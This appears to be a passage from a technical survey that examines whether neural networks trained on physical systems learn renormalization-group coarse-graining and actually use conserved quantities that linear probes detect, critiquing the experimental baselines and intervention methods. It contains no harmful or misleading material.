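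Ising configurations allow a second test that leaves the sites in place. At very high temperature the spins are independent, so the best denoiser for a site uses only that site's noisy value. Near $T_c$ the correlations reach across the lattice, so the denoiser's receptive field should be much wider at the same noise level, and the Wiener filter gives its approximate shape before training. If the architecture set the receptive field, it would be the same at both temperatures.

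## Does training produce the coarse-graining found in networks?

How well a local filter coarse-grains a lattice depends largely on what it keeps from each neighbourhood. Physicists have a precise theory of what is worth keeping, called the renormalization group, and some researchers have claimed that deep networks learn it from raw data.

### Block spins and the exponent ν

Divide a 64 by 64 Ising lattice into blocks of 2 by 2 spins, and replace each block with one spin that takes the majority value, or a random value if there is a tie. The result is a 32 by 32 lattice of block spins. The same step then gives a 16 by 16 lattice, and so on. If $P(h\mid s)$ is the probability that the rule turns spins $s$ into block spins $h$, the block spins follow an energy function $H'$ of their own,

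$$e^{-H'(h)} = \sum_s P(h\mid s)\, e^{-H(s)}, \qquad H(s) = E(s)/T .$$

$H'$ again couples neighbouring spins, but also contains weaker couplings between diagonal neighbours, groups of four spins and so on. The renormalization group describes how all these couplings change as the step is repeated.

At the critical temperature, the couplings approach a fixed point, where further steps no longer change them. With blocks of width $b$, each step multiplies a small deviation from the fixed point by a factor $b^y$. Physicists call the deviation relevant if $y$ is positive, so that it grows, and irrelevant if $y$ is negative, so that it shrinks. Temperature is relevant, while the shape of the lattice and a weak diagonal coupling are irrelevant. Systems that differ only in irrelevant details approach the same fixed point and so behave alike at large scales, which physicists call universality.

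They also share critical exponents. The correlation length $\xi$ is the distance over which spins remain correlated, and near $T_c$ it grows as $|T-T_c|^{-\nu}$. One step divides $\xi$, measured in lattice spacings, by $b$ and multiplies the distance from $T_c$ by $b^{y_t}$, where $y_t$ is the value of $y$ for temperature. These changes are consistent with the power law only if $\nu = 1/y_t$. For the two-dimensional Ising model, $\nu$ is exactly 1, so a step with 2 by 2 blocks doubles the distance from $T_c$.

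### The claim of an exact mapping

In 2014, Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab claimed an exact mapping between this procedure and deep learning. Their networks were stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has visible units $v_i$, which hold the data, and hidden units $h_j$, and gives each joint state a probability proportional to $e^{-E(v,h)}$ with

$$E(v,h) = -\sum_{ij} v_i W_{ij} h_j - \sum_i a_i v_i - \sum_j b_j h_j .$$

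Training adjusts the weights until the machine generates visible states with roughly the probabilities they have in the data. The states of the hidden units then serve as data for the next machine. Mehta and Schwab identified each machine in the stack with one step of renormalization.

To derive the mapping, we write the block rule as $P(h\mid v) = e^{T(v,h)}$, where $T$ is here a function, not the temperature, and set $T(v,h) = H(v) - E(v,h)$. If the machine reproduces the data perfectly, these probabilities add up to 1 for every $v$, and $H'$ is the energy function of the machine's hidden units.

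De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, showed why this proves little. The equations constrain the distributions of the visible and hidden units, but barely constrain how the two are related. They still hold if the hidden units are independent of the visible ones. A rule that ignores the lattice and sets each block spin by a coin toss would therefore satisfy them, although it keeps no information about the lattice. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained machines coarse-grain as physicists do.

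### A network trained to find block spins

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, changed the network's training objective. They compressed a small block of spins $v$ into a hidden spin $h$ and looked for the rule that maximised the mutual information $I(h;e)$ between $h$ and the environment $e$, the spins farther away. A buffer of unused spins separated the block from the environment. Without it, $I(h;e)$ could be high just because $h$ recorded short-range correlations that have no effect at a distance.

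The researchers chose the size and shape of the block, the buffer and the objective, and they applied one rule to the whole lattice. Training determined only the rule's weights. A 2 by 2 block has four weights, plus a constant, and the probability that $h$ points up is a logistic function of the weighted sum of the four spins. Two further Boltzmann machines, trained in the usual way, estimated the probabilities of the data that the objective requires.

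After training on Ising configurations, the four weights were equal, which is the majority rule. Rotations and reflections of the lattice can move any corner of the block to any other, so equal weights are an obvious candidate. But the best rule could also copy a single spin and ignore the other three. Koch-Janusz and Ringel calculated that on a one-dimensional chain, copying one spin at the end of a long block keeps about twice as much information as averaging the spins at both ends. Training on the square lattice therefore did select the majority rule over copying, although four random weights already have the same sign one time in eight.

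Larger blocks provide better evidence. With 4 by 4 and 6 by 6 blocks, the weights became large along the edge of the block and small in the middle, because the spins at the edge are most directly connected to the environment. This pattern differs from the majority rule, so nobody had written it into the design. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also show the weights of a 6 by 6 block before training and at several points during it, and the edge pattern develops as training proceeds.

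They then applied the 2 by 2 version repeatedly to lattices of 128 by 128 spins, training a new rule at each scale, until 16 by 16 spins were left. Lattices that started below $T_c$ became colder with each step and those that started above it became hotter, as the theory requires. The temperature where the direction changed gave $T_c$ to within 1%, and the rate of change gave $\nu \approx 1.0 \pm 0.15$. They report no exponent for an untrained or random rule.

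The objective is close to Wentworth's description of a natural abstraction. The experiment shows that a network can find such an abstraction when its training rewards exactly that. It is weaker evidence that networks trained on other objectives would find the same abstraction.

### Dimers and irrelevant pairs

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's second experiment tests this directly. In the dimer model, dominoes cover a lattice so that every site belongs to exactly one domino, and all such coverings are equally likely. The large-scale behaviour depends on a quantity that resembles an electric field. This quantity is strong where the dominoes are staggered like bricks and averages to zero where they line up in columns.

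They added tightly coupled pairs of spins to this model. The two spins in a pair nearly always matched, but each pair was independent of the dominoes and of every other pair. The network that maximised mutual information with the environment gave these spins weights of zero, and its hidden units responded to the staggered patterns. A Boltzmann machine trained in the usual way learned the spin pairs instead when it had few hidden units. Once it had enough units to cover all the pairs, the remaining ones learned domino patterns, but these looked more like the columns, where the field vanishes.

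Training produced different variables in the two networks because their objectives differed, and only one of those variables matters at large scales. Knowing that the two spins in a pair agree provides almost one bit per pair for reproducing the data, but it doesn't help predict a distant environment. Both networks were Boltzmann machines and received the same data, so neither the architecture nor the data alone determined which variable appeared.

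Gökmen and colleagues (2021) later applied the same strategy to dimers with more precision. *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) reports that they recovered the field and estimated its scaling dimension as 1.00037, where theory gives 1. The scaling dimension $\Delta$ describes how quickly correlations fall with distance $r$, in proportion to $r^{-2\Delta}$. In Freeborn's view, the result answers the worry that the majority rule is too easy to find, because the dominoes are discrete and the learned field cannot be a smoothed copy of a continuous input.

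The scaling dimension of 1 identifies the field less well than the learned weights do. If the dominoes do not interact, the correlation between two distant dominoes falls as $1/r^2$, so a filter that only recorded whether one particular link was covered would also have a scaling dimension of 1.

### What a correct exponent says about the rule

The same doubt applies to $\nu$. One simple rule keeps the top left spin of each 2 by 2 block and discards the other three. The correlation between two new spins at distance $r$ equals that between two old spins at distance $2r$, so the correlation length is exactly halved. Computing $\nu$ from the correlation length therefore gives the right answer with this rule, although nothing has been learned.

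Other local rules behave similarly. Let $G(r)$ be the correlation between two spins at distance $r$. For two block spins far apart, the correlation is approximately $A^2\,G(br)$, where the constant $A$ measures how strongly the rule responds to the local magnetization. Changing the weights changes $A$ but not the rate at which the correlation decays. A rule with random weights therefore also gives the right $\nu$, unless its weights nearly cancel and the signal is lost in noise. Koch-Janusz and Ringel note more generally in their supplement that an exact transformation of this kind preserves critical behaviour whatever its weights.

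Their experiment is somewhat stricter than this suggests, because it also tracked the effective temperature of the block spins. Under the rule that keeps one spin in four, the average product of two neighbouring spins at $T_c$ falls from 0.707 to 0.595 after one step and to about 0.50 after two, so a temperature estimated from neighbouring spins would rise. Under the learned rule, a lattice that started at $T_c$ stayed there within measurement accuracy. This excludes the rule that keeps one spin in four, but probably not the many rules that resemble a majority vote.

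More precise measurements can distinguish between good rules. In *Optimal Real-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations with Artificial Neural Networks*, Chung and Kao (2019) trained a rule on 10,000 critical configurations of a 32 by 32 lattice. They then estimated $y_t$, whose exact value is 1, from a million other configurations and compared the result with earlier published values for the majority rule.

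| Rule | $y_t$ after one step | $y_t$ after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.967 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.003 |
| Learned | 1.0001 ± 0.0011 | 1.0016 ± 0.0010 |

After one step, the learned rule is better by about ten times the statistical error. After two steps, both rules are within 0.4% of the exact value, so the learned rule mainly gained a faster approach to the fixed point. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's result has an uncertainty of 0.15, which is more than four times the largest error in the table and too large to have revealed any of this.

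Chung and Kao also computed the exponent at different stages of training and found that it approached 1. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an untrained baseline for an exponent. The baseline is weak, though, because the weights started near zero, where the rule is close to a coin toss. Random weights of the same size as the trained ones would be a fairer comparison.

Chung and Kao's rule came from a Boltzmann machine's usual objective, which Koch-Janusz and Ringel had found to pick out the wrong variables. The two results do not really conflict, because in the plain Ising model the most obvious regularity in the data, the alignment of spins over large regions, is also what matters at large scales. Koch-Janusz and Ringel added the spin pairs to the dimers specifically to separate the two. Chung and Kao also imposed an 8 by 8 window and used the same filter everywhere, so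 the network did not have to learn locality.

To find out how little a network needs to learn, Rançon, Rançon and colleagues (2025), in *Dreaming up scale invariance via inverse renormalization group*, trained networks to run the majority rule backwards, turning each block spin into four plausible spins. The smallest network copies each block spin four times, applies a 3 by 3 filter, and draws each new spin at random with a probability that depends on the result. They required the filter to respect the rotations and reflections of the lattice, so it has only three free weights, one each for the centre, the sides and the corners.

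This network, applied repeatedly from as little as a single spin, generated large lattices with the right critical scaling of quantities such as the magnetic susceptibility. Adding layers did not help significantly. Training still had to set the three weights, since a network that reproduces critical lattices needs different values from one that reproduces cold ones. But the designers supplied the rest, including locality, which helps a great deal. In *Learning Coarse-Graining Transformations in the 2D Ising Model*, a convolutional network trained to coarse-grain lattices outperformed a fully connected one by a factor of 648, with far fewer weights.

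### Boltzmann machines compared with block spins

Two studies have compared ordinary Boltzmann machines with renormalization in detail. Taylor (2023), in *A Deep Dive into the Connections*, rebuilt Mehta and Schwab's set-up with three stacked machines, which reduced 64 by 64 lattices to 1024, 256 and then 64 hidden units. Every hidden unit was connected to every unit in the layer below, but after training, each first-layer unit had large weights only on a small cluster of neighbouring spins. Taylor then multiplied the weights of successive layers and found that many third-layer units depended on larger clusters, much as block spins would after three renormalization steps.

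Training must have produced these clusters, because random weights in a fully connected machine have no spatial pattern. Taylor followed Mehta and Schwab in adding a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes small ones to zero. Some critics think this favours local solutions, but the penalty can only make the weights sparse. It contains no information about which spins are neighbours, so the data must be what makes the remaining weights lie next to each other.

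The numbers matched less well than the pictures. Taylor treated the hidden units of each layer as a small Ising lattice, estimated the correlation length at several temperatures, and fitted $\nu$. For comparison, the same fit was applied to block spins and to configurations simulated directly:

| Layer | Boltzmann machine | Block spins | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.174 | 0.983 | 1.178 |
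| 2 | 0.729 | 0.969 | 1.452 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.972 | 1.933 |

Taylor concluded that the machines resemble renormalization qualitatively but are quantitatively inconsistent with it. The fitted exponents in the last column are evidently unreliable on such small lattices, because a correct simulation of the Ising model should give 1 and the fit returned almost 2. Even so, the third layer differs from the block spins, because its correlation lengths were close to zero.

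Noise may account for part of this difference. In a test without a network, Taylor made the block rule random, so that a block with average spin $m_b$ became an up spin with probability $1/(1+e^{-w m_b})$. With $w=20$, the rule is almost a majority vote, and the fit gave $\nu = 0.999$. With $w=1$, the fit gave $\nu = 0$, and Taylor concluded that a rule this noisy is not a valid form of renormalization.

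This result is more likely an artifact of the fit than a real exception to the argument that nearly any local rule preserves $\nu$. With $w=1$, even a block whose spins all point up gives an up spin only 73% of the time. The average output of such a block is 0.46, so the noise reduces the correlation between two different block spins to at most $0.46^2 \approx 0.21$. It does so at every distance, which leaves the rate of decay nearly unchanged. However, Taylor's fitting formula equals 1 at distance zero and has no overall factor to account for the drop, so the fit probably returns a very short correlation length instead. Hidden units in a Boltzmann machine are random in the same way, so the zero in the third layer could have the same cause.

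In the first of several comparisons, De Mello Koch and colleagues passed configurations of a 10 by 10 lattice back and forth between the two layers of a trained machine. After 26 passes, the magnetization gave a scaling dimension of 0.126 for the spins, close to the exact value of 1/8. For the local energy, whose exact scaling dimension is 1, the estimates never settled, although the original simulation data gave 1.02 ± 0.04. The machine reproduced the longest-range correlations but missed those at shorter range. Unlike block-spin renormalization, the procedure also keeps the number of spins constant and drives configurations towards the critical temperature rather than away from it.

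They then stacked machines and mapped how strongly each hidden unit correlated with each spin of the original lattice. The maps had bright spots, like those of block spins. To measure the size of the spots, they multiplied each map's values at two sites and averaged the product over all hidden units. This average fell with the distance between the sites for both methods, but not for maps of white noise.

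White noise is too weak a baseline here, because an untrained machine would not produce it. Suppose a hidden unit has small random weights $W_j$, so that its average output is roughly $\sum_j W_j s_j$. Its correlation with spin $i$ is then

$$\langle s_i h\rangle \approx \sum_j C_{ij} W_j ,$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between two spins. The random weights are noise, but the map is that noise blurred by the correlations of the lattice, which are long near $T_c$. Averaged over many units, the product of the map's values at sites $i$ and $j$ is proportional to $\sum_k C_{ik}C_{kj}$, and this also falls with distance. The falling curve is thus no evidence of training. Compact bright spots might be, since blurred noise should give broader and fainter ones, but de Mello Koch and colleagues did not include an untrained machine.

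In their final test, De Mello Koch and colleagues used a separate network to estimate the temperature of each layer's output. For input at $T=2$, below $T_c$, the temperature jumped to a high value after the first machine and did not change after the second. Block spins from a lattice below $T_c$ should instead become colder, and they took this mismatch as a reason to doubt that each layer performs one step of renormalization. But a noisy rule would also make the output look hotter, so this mismatch, too, may partly reflect random hidden units.

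### When a learned variable counts as physical

A philosopher might object that it doesn't matter where a variable came from if it is the right one for describing the system. Freeborn addresses this question by calling a learned variable *effective* if the relationship it is supposed to govern survives every change that the relevant physical theory treats as irrelevant, and a *proxy* if some such change breaks the relationship. For example, snow in the background is a proxy for a classifier that uses it to tell wolves from huskies, because the classifier fails on a wolf photographed indoors.

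A variable is *certified* when there is good reason to believe the relationship survives all these changes, including untested ones. Which changes count as irrelevant must be decided independently of where the variable succeeds. Otherwise, its defenders could explain away any failure by calling the change that caused it relevant.

Freeborn argues that Koch-Janusz and Ringel's block spin meets this standard, for three reasons that work only in combination:

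- The theory of the renormalization group specifies the range. Changing the shape of the lattice or adding a weak coupling between more distant spins should make no difference, while changing the number of dimensions may.
- Work by Gordon and colleagues (2021) shows that, under suitable assumptions, compressing a block while keeping information about a distant environment preserves the quantities with the lowest scaling dimensions. These are the ones whose correlations reach farthest.
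- The results for $\nu$ and for the dimers agree with values known from theory.

The agreement with known values is the weakest of the three, because rules that learned nothing could pass the same tests. Freeborn accepts that one exponent from one model would not be enough. The zero weights on the irrelevant spin pairs would be a better check of the method than either number, because a random rule would fail that check.

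Freeborn's contrasting case is softness, a weighted sum of measurements of a particle's surroundings in a liquid that is turning into a glass. A linear classifier learned the weights from simulations, and about 90% of the particles that are about to move have positive softness. But no agreed theory of glasses predicts which materials and conditions this relationship should hold for. Freeborn therefore considers softness uncertified, though being uncertified does not make it a proxy.

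Training is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to be certified as a good physical variable. The majority rule is a good physical variable even when a person writes it down without a network, and a block rule with random weights may preserve the same large-scale behaviour. Training produced the weights that define softness, and it also produced the Boltzmann machine's detectors for spin pairs, which have no role in the large-scale physics of the dimers. Training does matter to one part of Freeborn's argument. The compression theorem applies to rules that come close to maximising the objective, so it doesn't justify trusting an untrained rule, even a good one.

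## Does the network use the quantity that a probe finds?

A pendulum with angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$ has the energy $H = \tfrac12\omega^2 - g\cos\theta$, which stays constant as it swings. A network that predicts the pendulum's next state has no need for this number. Over a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\theta_{t+1} \approx \theta_t + \omega_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} \approx \omega_t - g\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t ,$$

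so the angle and velocity are enough. A linear probe will probably find $H$ in the hidden layer anyway, because $H$ is a smooth function of two inputs, which even random units can approximate. To find out whether the network relies on the energy it encodes, a researcher has to change the encoded value and watch the prediction.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces part of the activations for one input, the target $s$, with the corresponding part for another, the donor $s'$. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, used a simple version that changes a single direction. They fitted a linear probe with weights $w$ to a conserved quantity $\varphi$, took the unit vector $u = w/\lVert w\rVert$, and computed

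$$h_{\text{new}} = h(s) + u\,\big(u\cdot h(s') - u\cdot h(s)\big).$$

On the new activations $h_{\text{new}}$, the probe gives the donor's value, but everything perpendicular to $u$ still comes from the target. The rest of the network then runs on $h_{\text{new}}$.

Let $g$ be a number read from the output, $\Delta g$ the change in it that the edit causes, and $\Delta\varphi = \varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$. Over many random pairs of target and donor, the transfer correlation is

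$$\tau = \mathrm{corr}(\Delta g, \Delta\varphi).$$

Liao and Cao interpret a $\tau$ near 1 as use and a $\tau$ near 0 as no use.

A correlation ignores the size of an effect. Suppose the output is a weighted sum $v\cdot h$ of the edited layer and the probe is exact. Then

$$\Delta g = (v\cdot u)\,\big(u\cdot h(s') - u\cdot h(s)\big) = \frac{v\cdot u}{\lVert w\rVert}\,\Delta\varphi ,$$

and $\tau$ is $+1$ or $-1$ however small $v\cdot u$ is, unless it is exactly zero. The slope of $\Delta g$ against $\Delta\varphi$, which Liao and Cao also report, distinguishes a strong effect from a negligible one.

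### Energy that a network encodes but may not need

Liao and Cao measured $\tau$ in two ways. One used the network's own prediction of the next state. The other used a head, a small extra network that they trained to compute the conserved quantity, or something that depends on it, from the frozen activations. For the pendulum, the head's target was the angle at which it turns back, which the energy $H$ determines through $\cos\theta_{\max} = -H/g$.

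| System | Quantity | Probe $R^2$ | $\tau$, network's own prediction | $\tau$, trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical oscillator | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle under a central force | angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Planet in orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

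Poseidon-B is a pretrained model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters. The other networks were small ones that Liao and Cao trained themselves.

As controls, they repeated the swap along a random direction and along the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled values. Both gave a $\tau$ near zero, so not every edit produces a high $\tau$. These controls cannot show that a low $\tau$ means the network does not use the quantity.

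Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity, but the network is the same in both of their measurements, so its use of energy cannot have changed. Only the head is new, and they trained it to use energy. If the head were linear and fitted perfectly, it would be the probe, and $\tau$ would be 1 by construction. The head is better understood as a positive control showing that the edit can deliver the donor's energy to a component that reads it.

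Liao and Cao's results for the wave equation are better evidence that the objective matters, because they trained one network to predict the next state and another to output the energy. A linear probe for the energy had an $R^2$ of only 0.13 on the first network and 0.99 on the second. This makes sense because the wave equation is linear, so the next state is a weighted sum of the current values, while the energy is a sum of squares. They nevertheless list the wave equation among the systems whose energy is decodable but unused, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 that appears to come from the second network.

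### What a τ of zero can miss

For the network's own prediction, Liao and Cao describe $g$ as a single output coordinate that is sensitive to the conserved quantity. This choice causes a problem that is easiest to see in an extreme case. Suppose the edit replaces the entire layer with the donor's activations, so that the network predicts the donor's next state. Since target and donor are independent draws from the same data,

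$$\mathrm{cov}(\Delta g, \Delta\varphi) = 2\,\mathrm{cov}(g,\varphi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau = \mathrm{corr}(g,\varphi).$$

For the pendulum, this is zero because reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $\omega$ leaves the energy unchanged but reverses both predicted coordinates. So $\tau$ would be zero even though the edit had replaced all the information the network had about the target. For the same reason, $|m|$ is uncorrelated with every spin in a symmetric Ising sample.

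The same symmetry applies to the oscillator, the central force, the orbit and the wave. So neither a $\tau$ near zero nor a slope near zero shows that the edit left these predictions unchanged. Liao and Cao are probably right that the pendulum network doesn't use energy, since the equations of motion don't require it, but this measurement can't establish that. Using the energy of the predicted state as $g$ would avoid the cancellation.

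Linear momentum does change sign with the velocities, and is the exception in their results. For two masses on a spring, they report a $\tau$ of −1.02 in one place, which is impossible for a correlation, and −0.69 in another. They treat this case as confounded. Momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities that the network predicts, so editing it changes the output whether or not the network uses momentum as such. When they replaced the output with a head trained on $\mathrm{asinh}(P)$, a nonlinear function of the momentum $P$, $\tau$ became +0.60. They attribute the change to the nonlinearity, but they also list a $\tau$ of +1.00 for momentum with an ordinary head, so adding a head is enough to explain the change.

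$\tau$ can also be low because a layer encodes the energy in several directions, so changing one leaves the others intact. Liao and Cao varied the width of a pendulum network with a head that outputs the energy. As the width increased from 16 to 64 units, the probe's $R^2$ stayed at 0.98 while $\tau$ fell from 0.70 to 0.19, although the output depends on energy at every width. With a more conservative estimator, $\tau$ for the pendulum's head was 0.173, with a 95% interval from 0.061 to 0.284. They acknowledge that their values are lower bounds on use, so a value near zero does not rule out use.

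Information can also bypass the edit in Poseidon-B because the model is a U-Net. Its skip connections carry activations from early layers past the middle of the network to later ones, so an edit in the middle does not change those activations.

Liao and Cao also tested whether $\tau$ predicts how a network performs under new conditions. They used twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe found the relevant quantity with an $R^2$ of 1.00 in all twelve, but under new conditions six had an accuracy of about 0.14 and the other six about 1.00. The difference between the head's $\tau$ and that of the network's own prediction was about −0.13 in the failing models and +0.66 in the others, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.97. Because the models form two tight clusters, any measure that separates the clusters has a correlation close to 1, so this result is little evidence that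 the measure can predict smaller differences in accuracy. The experiment does show that a network can rely completely on a shortcut even when a probe scores perfectly.

### Does a model of orbits apply Newton's law?

Another way to test whether a network uses a quantity is to give it a new task that depends on that quantity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If the network's predictions had been based on Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn the new task.

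They first gave the network the true force at 1% of the points for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. A simple method that copied the forces from the two most similar known states did well, so the examples contained enough information. They then fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The true law is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$, but five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.

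Force might be an unrepresentative task, so Vafa and colleagues also used 100 made-up ones. For each, they drew a random linear function of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on 100 examples. A network that generalises from the physical state should give similar answers for similar states, but these copies often did not.

They ran a similar test on the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. On new tasks, a transformer pretrained on games scored 0.703 for giving such sequences the same answer, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708, so pretraining had not made the network more likely to treat identical boards alike.

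### When the test changes the network

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the network that makes the new predictions is no longer the one under study. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on frozen activations. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the correlations with the true force were:

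| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning had greatly altered the activations in the deeper layers. Among the units whose weights changed most, the best correlations with a planet's speed and its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, but the best correlations with mass did not fall. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

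The opposite error occurred with simulations of a supernova. None of the four networks had learned to predict the simulation well, and probes on their frozen activations had correlations of at most about 0.2 with the true energy. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, because the network had learned something new about the energy during fine-tuning.

These results show that fine-tuning does not reliably measure what a network encoded beforehand. They do not refute Vafa and colleagues, who asked whether the network relies on Newtonian mechanics when it learns something new, not whether the force was decodable. Narrow data also cannot fully explain the strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on 10,000 varied solar systems. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their own probe adds $1/r^2$ to an unexplained function of distance and star mass, whereas in Newton's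 law the masses multiply $1/r^2$.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7000 bins and given each bin its own random vector, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, since a linear probe recovered the coordinate from these vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained new transformers directly on the coordinates and varied how many past positions each network received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With two positions, they recovered the shape with about 0.9 and the force with 0.999. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network fits ellipses, as Kepler did, and the second computes forces, as Newton did.

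They did not intervene on the activations, and for the network with two positions a high score for force was almost unavoidable. For small time steps, Newton's law gives

$$r_{t+1} - 2r_t + r_{t-1} \approx \Delta t^2\,F ,$$

where $F$ is the force per unit of mass. If a layer linearly encodes the predicted position and still contains the two inputs, a linear probe can work out the force by subtraction. A network that predicts well from two positions must compute something equivalent to the force, but this follows from the task and would be true without a probe. The built-in limit on what the network could see largely determined the result, much as small filters favour the energy in the Ising model.

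### Energy in a language model

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen3-14B, a language model not trained specifically on mechanics. They gave it the positions of three masses joined by springs, written as digits, and asked it to predict the third mass's motion for the next 32 steps. Its predictions improved as the history grew from 32 to 512 steps.

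They correlated each activation separately with the total energy, instead of fitting a probe, and looked at the 30 strongest correlations in each of several layers. These correlations were well above those with random numbers of the same scale, and they grew with the length of the history.

The random baseline is a fair comparison only if its numbers stay constant along each trajectory, as energy does. Energy therefore takes only 20 different values across 20 trajectories. If activations also vary mainly between trajectories, the top 30 of the model's 5120 activations in a layer would have correlations with energy above about 0.59 by chance alone. With random numbers that change at each of the 640 steps, the top 30 correlations would exceed only about 0.11.

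Song and colleagues then asked whether the model uses these activations. They multiplied each activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted digits, which estimates how much the activation contributes to the prediction. They chose this over editing the activations because they considered it unclear how to construct a direction that steers a continuous physical quantity. In the middle layers, groups of activations that correlated more strongly with energy also contributed more. This held only for successful predictions, and there was no such relationship for the third mass's position.

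This is suggestive, but the gradient measures the contribution of the whole activation. If an activation has a correlation of 0.6 with energy, energy accounts for 36% of its variance, and the prediction may depend on the remaining 64%. The comparison with failed predictions is also limited, because in nearly all of them the model's output had collapsed to an almost constant value.

### Interventions that succeed too easily

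An intervention can also produce a positive result that is an artifact. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) fitted a linear probe to the activations of the model VideoMAE to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, then added the probe's weight vector to the activations. A large enough edit made the probe classify every video as impossible, and the reverse edit made it classify every video as possible. But Alam measured the outcome with the same probe, at layer 5, and adding a probe's weight vector to its input must raise its score, so the experiment does not show that VideoMAE uses the direction. Edits after layer 5 had no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that the relevant representation lies at layer 5 or earlier, but those edits could not have affected a probe at layer 5 wherever the representation lies.

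A more general problem arises when researchers fit the intervention itself. A quantity may not lie along one direction, so a common method learns an invertible map from the activations to new coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs, and maps the result back. Researchers hypothesize the steps by which the network computes its answer, then train the map to make swaps change the output as the hypothesis predicts. The share of swaps with the predicted outcome is the interchange intervention accuracy.

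In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that almost any hypothesis passes this test if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations, that each layer can produce every possible output from some set of activations, and that the network solves the task. The map can then act as a lookup table. In an Ising classifier, for example, it could identify both configurations from their activations, compute the output that the hypothesis predicts for the swap, and substitute activations that lead to that output. Pimentel and colleagues' argument that a perfect probe reveals nothing about a network also assumes that different inputs always give different activations.

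Their experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The hypothesis was that the model first determines the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the swaps were essentially 100% accurate for language models with random weights. On a simpler task of comparing numbers, an untrained network reached over 80%.

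Linear maps were a much better test. On the sentence task, their accuracy rose during training roughly in line with the model's own performance. It was sometimes higher than the model's, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. The nonlinear map also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation to new inputs should be central to such tests.

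Linear maps, like linear probes, can miss quantities that a network stores in a curved form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks store sequences this way, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role has a nonlinear representation. The flexible-map objection largely does not apply to Liao and Cao's edit of the network's own prediction, because they fitted the edit's direction to the energy values rather than to the outcome of the swap.

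### Testing for |m| in an Ising classifier

Suppose a network classifies Ising configurations as ordered or disordered, and a linear probe finds $|m|$ in a hidden layer. A test of whether the network uses $|m|$ should include the following controls:

1. *New data.* Fit the direction on some configurations and run the swaps on others, including some at temperatures that the fit did not cover.
2. *Matched pairs.* Choose targets and donors with the same energy but different $|m|$. Otherwise the swap may also transfer information about energy, which could change the classification by itself.
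3. *The network's own output.* Record how the swap changes the network's log-odds for the ordered phase, without a new head or probe. For the signed magnetization $m$, which can affect this output equally in both directions, record the size of the change as well as its correlation with $\Delta m$.
4. *A swap of the whole layer.* Replacing all activations with the donor's shows how large an effect is possible with these pairs. If even this leaves the output unchanged, the pairs or the readout are unsuitable for the test.
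5. *Other directions.* Swap along random directions and along the direction of a control quantity such as $|m_\tau|$, scaled so that the activations change by the same amount.
6. *Repeated removal.* If the effect is small, fit a new probe to what remains after removing the first direction, and swap both directions together. Continue until no linear probe finds $|m|$ in the remainder. A small effect is good evidence against use only after this step.
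7. *Untrained hidden layers.* Repeat the test on a network with random hidden layers and a trained output layer. If the effect is just as large there, training the original network's hidden layers was not necessary for it.
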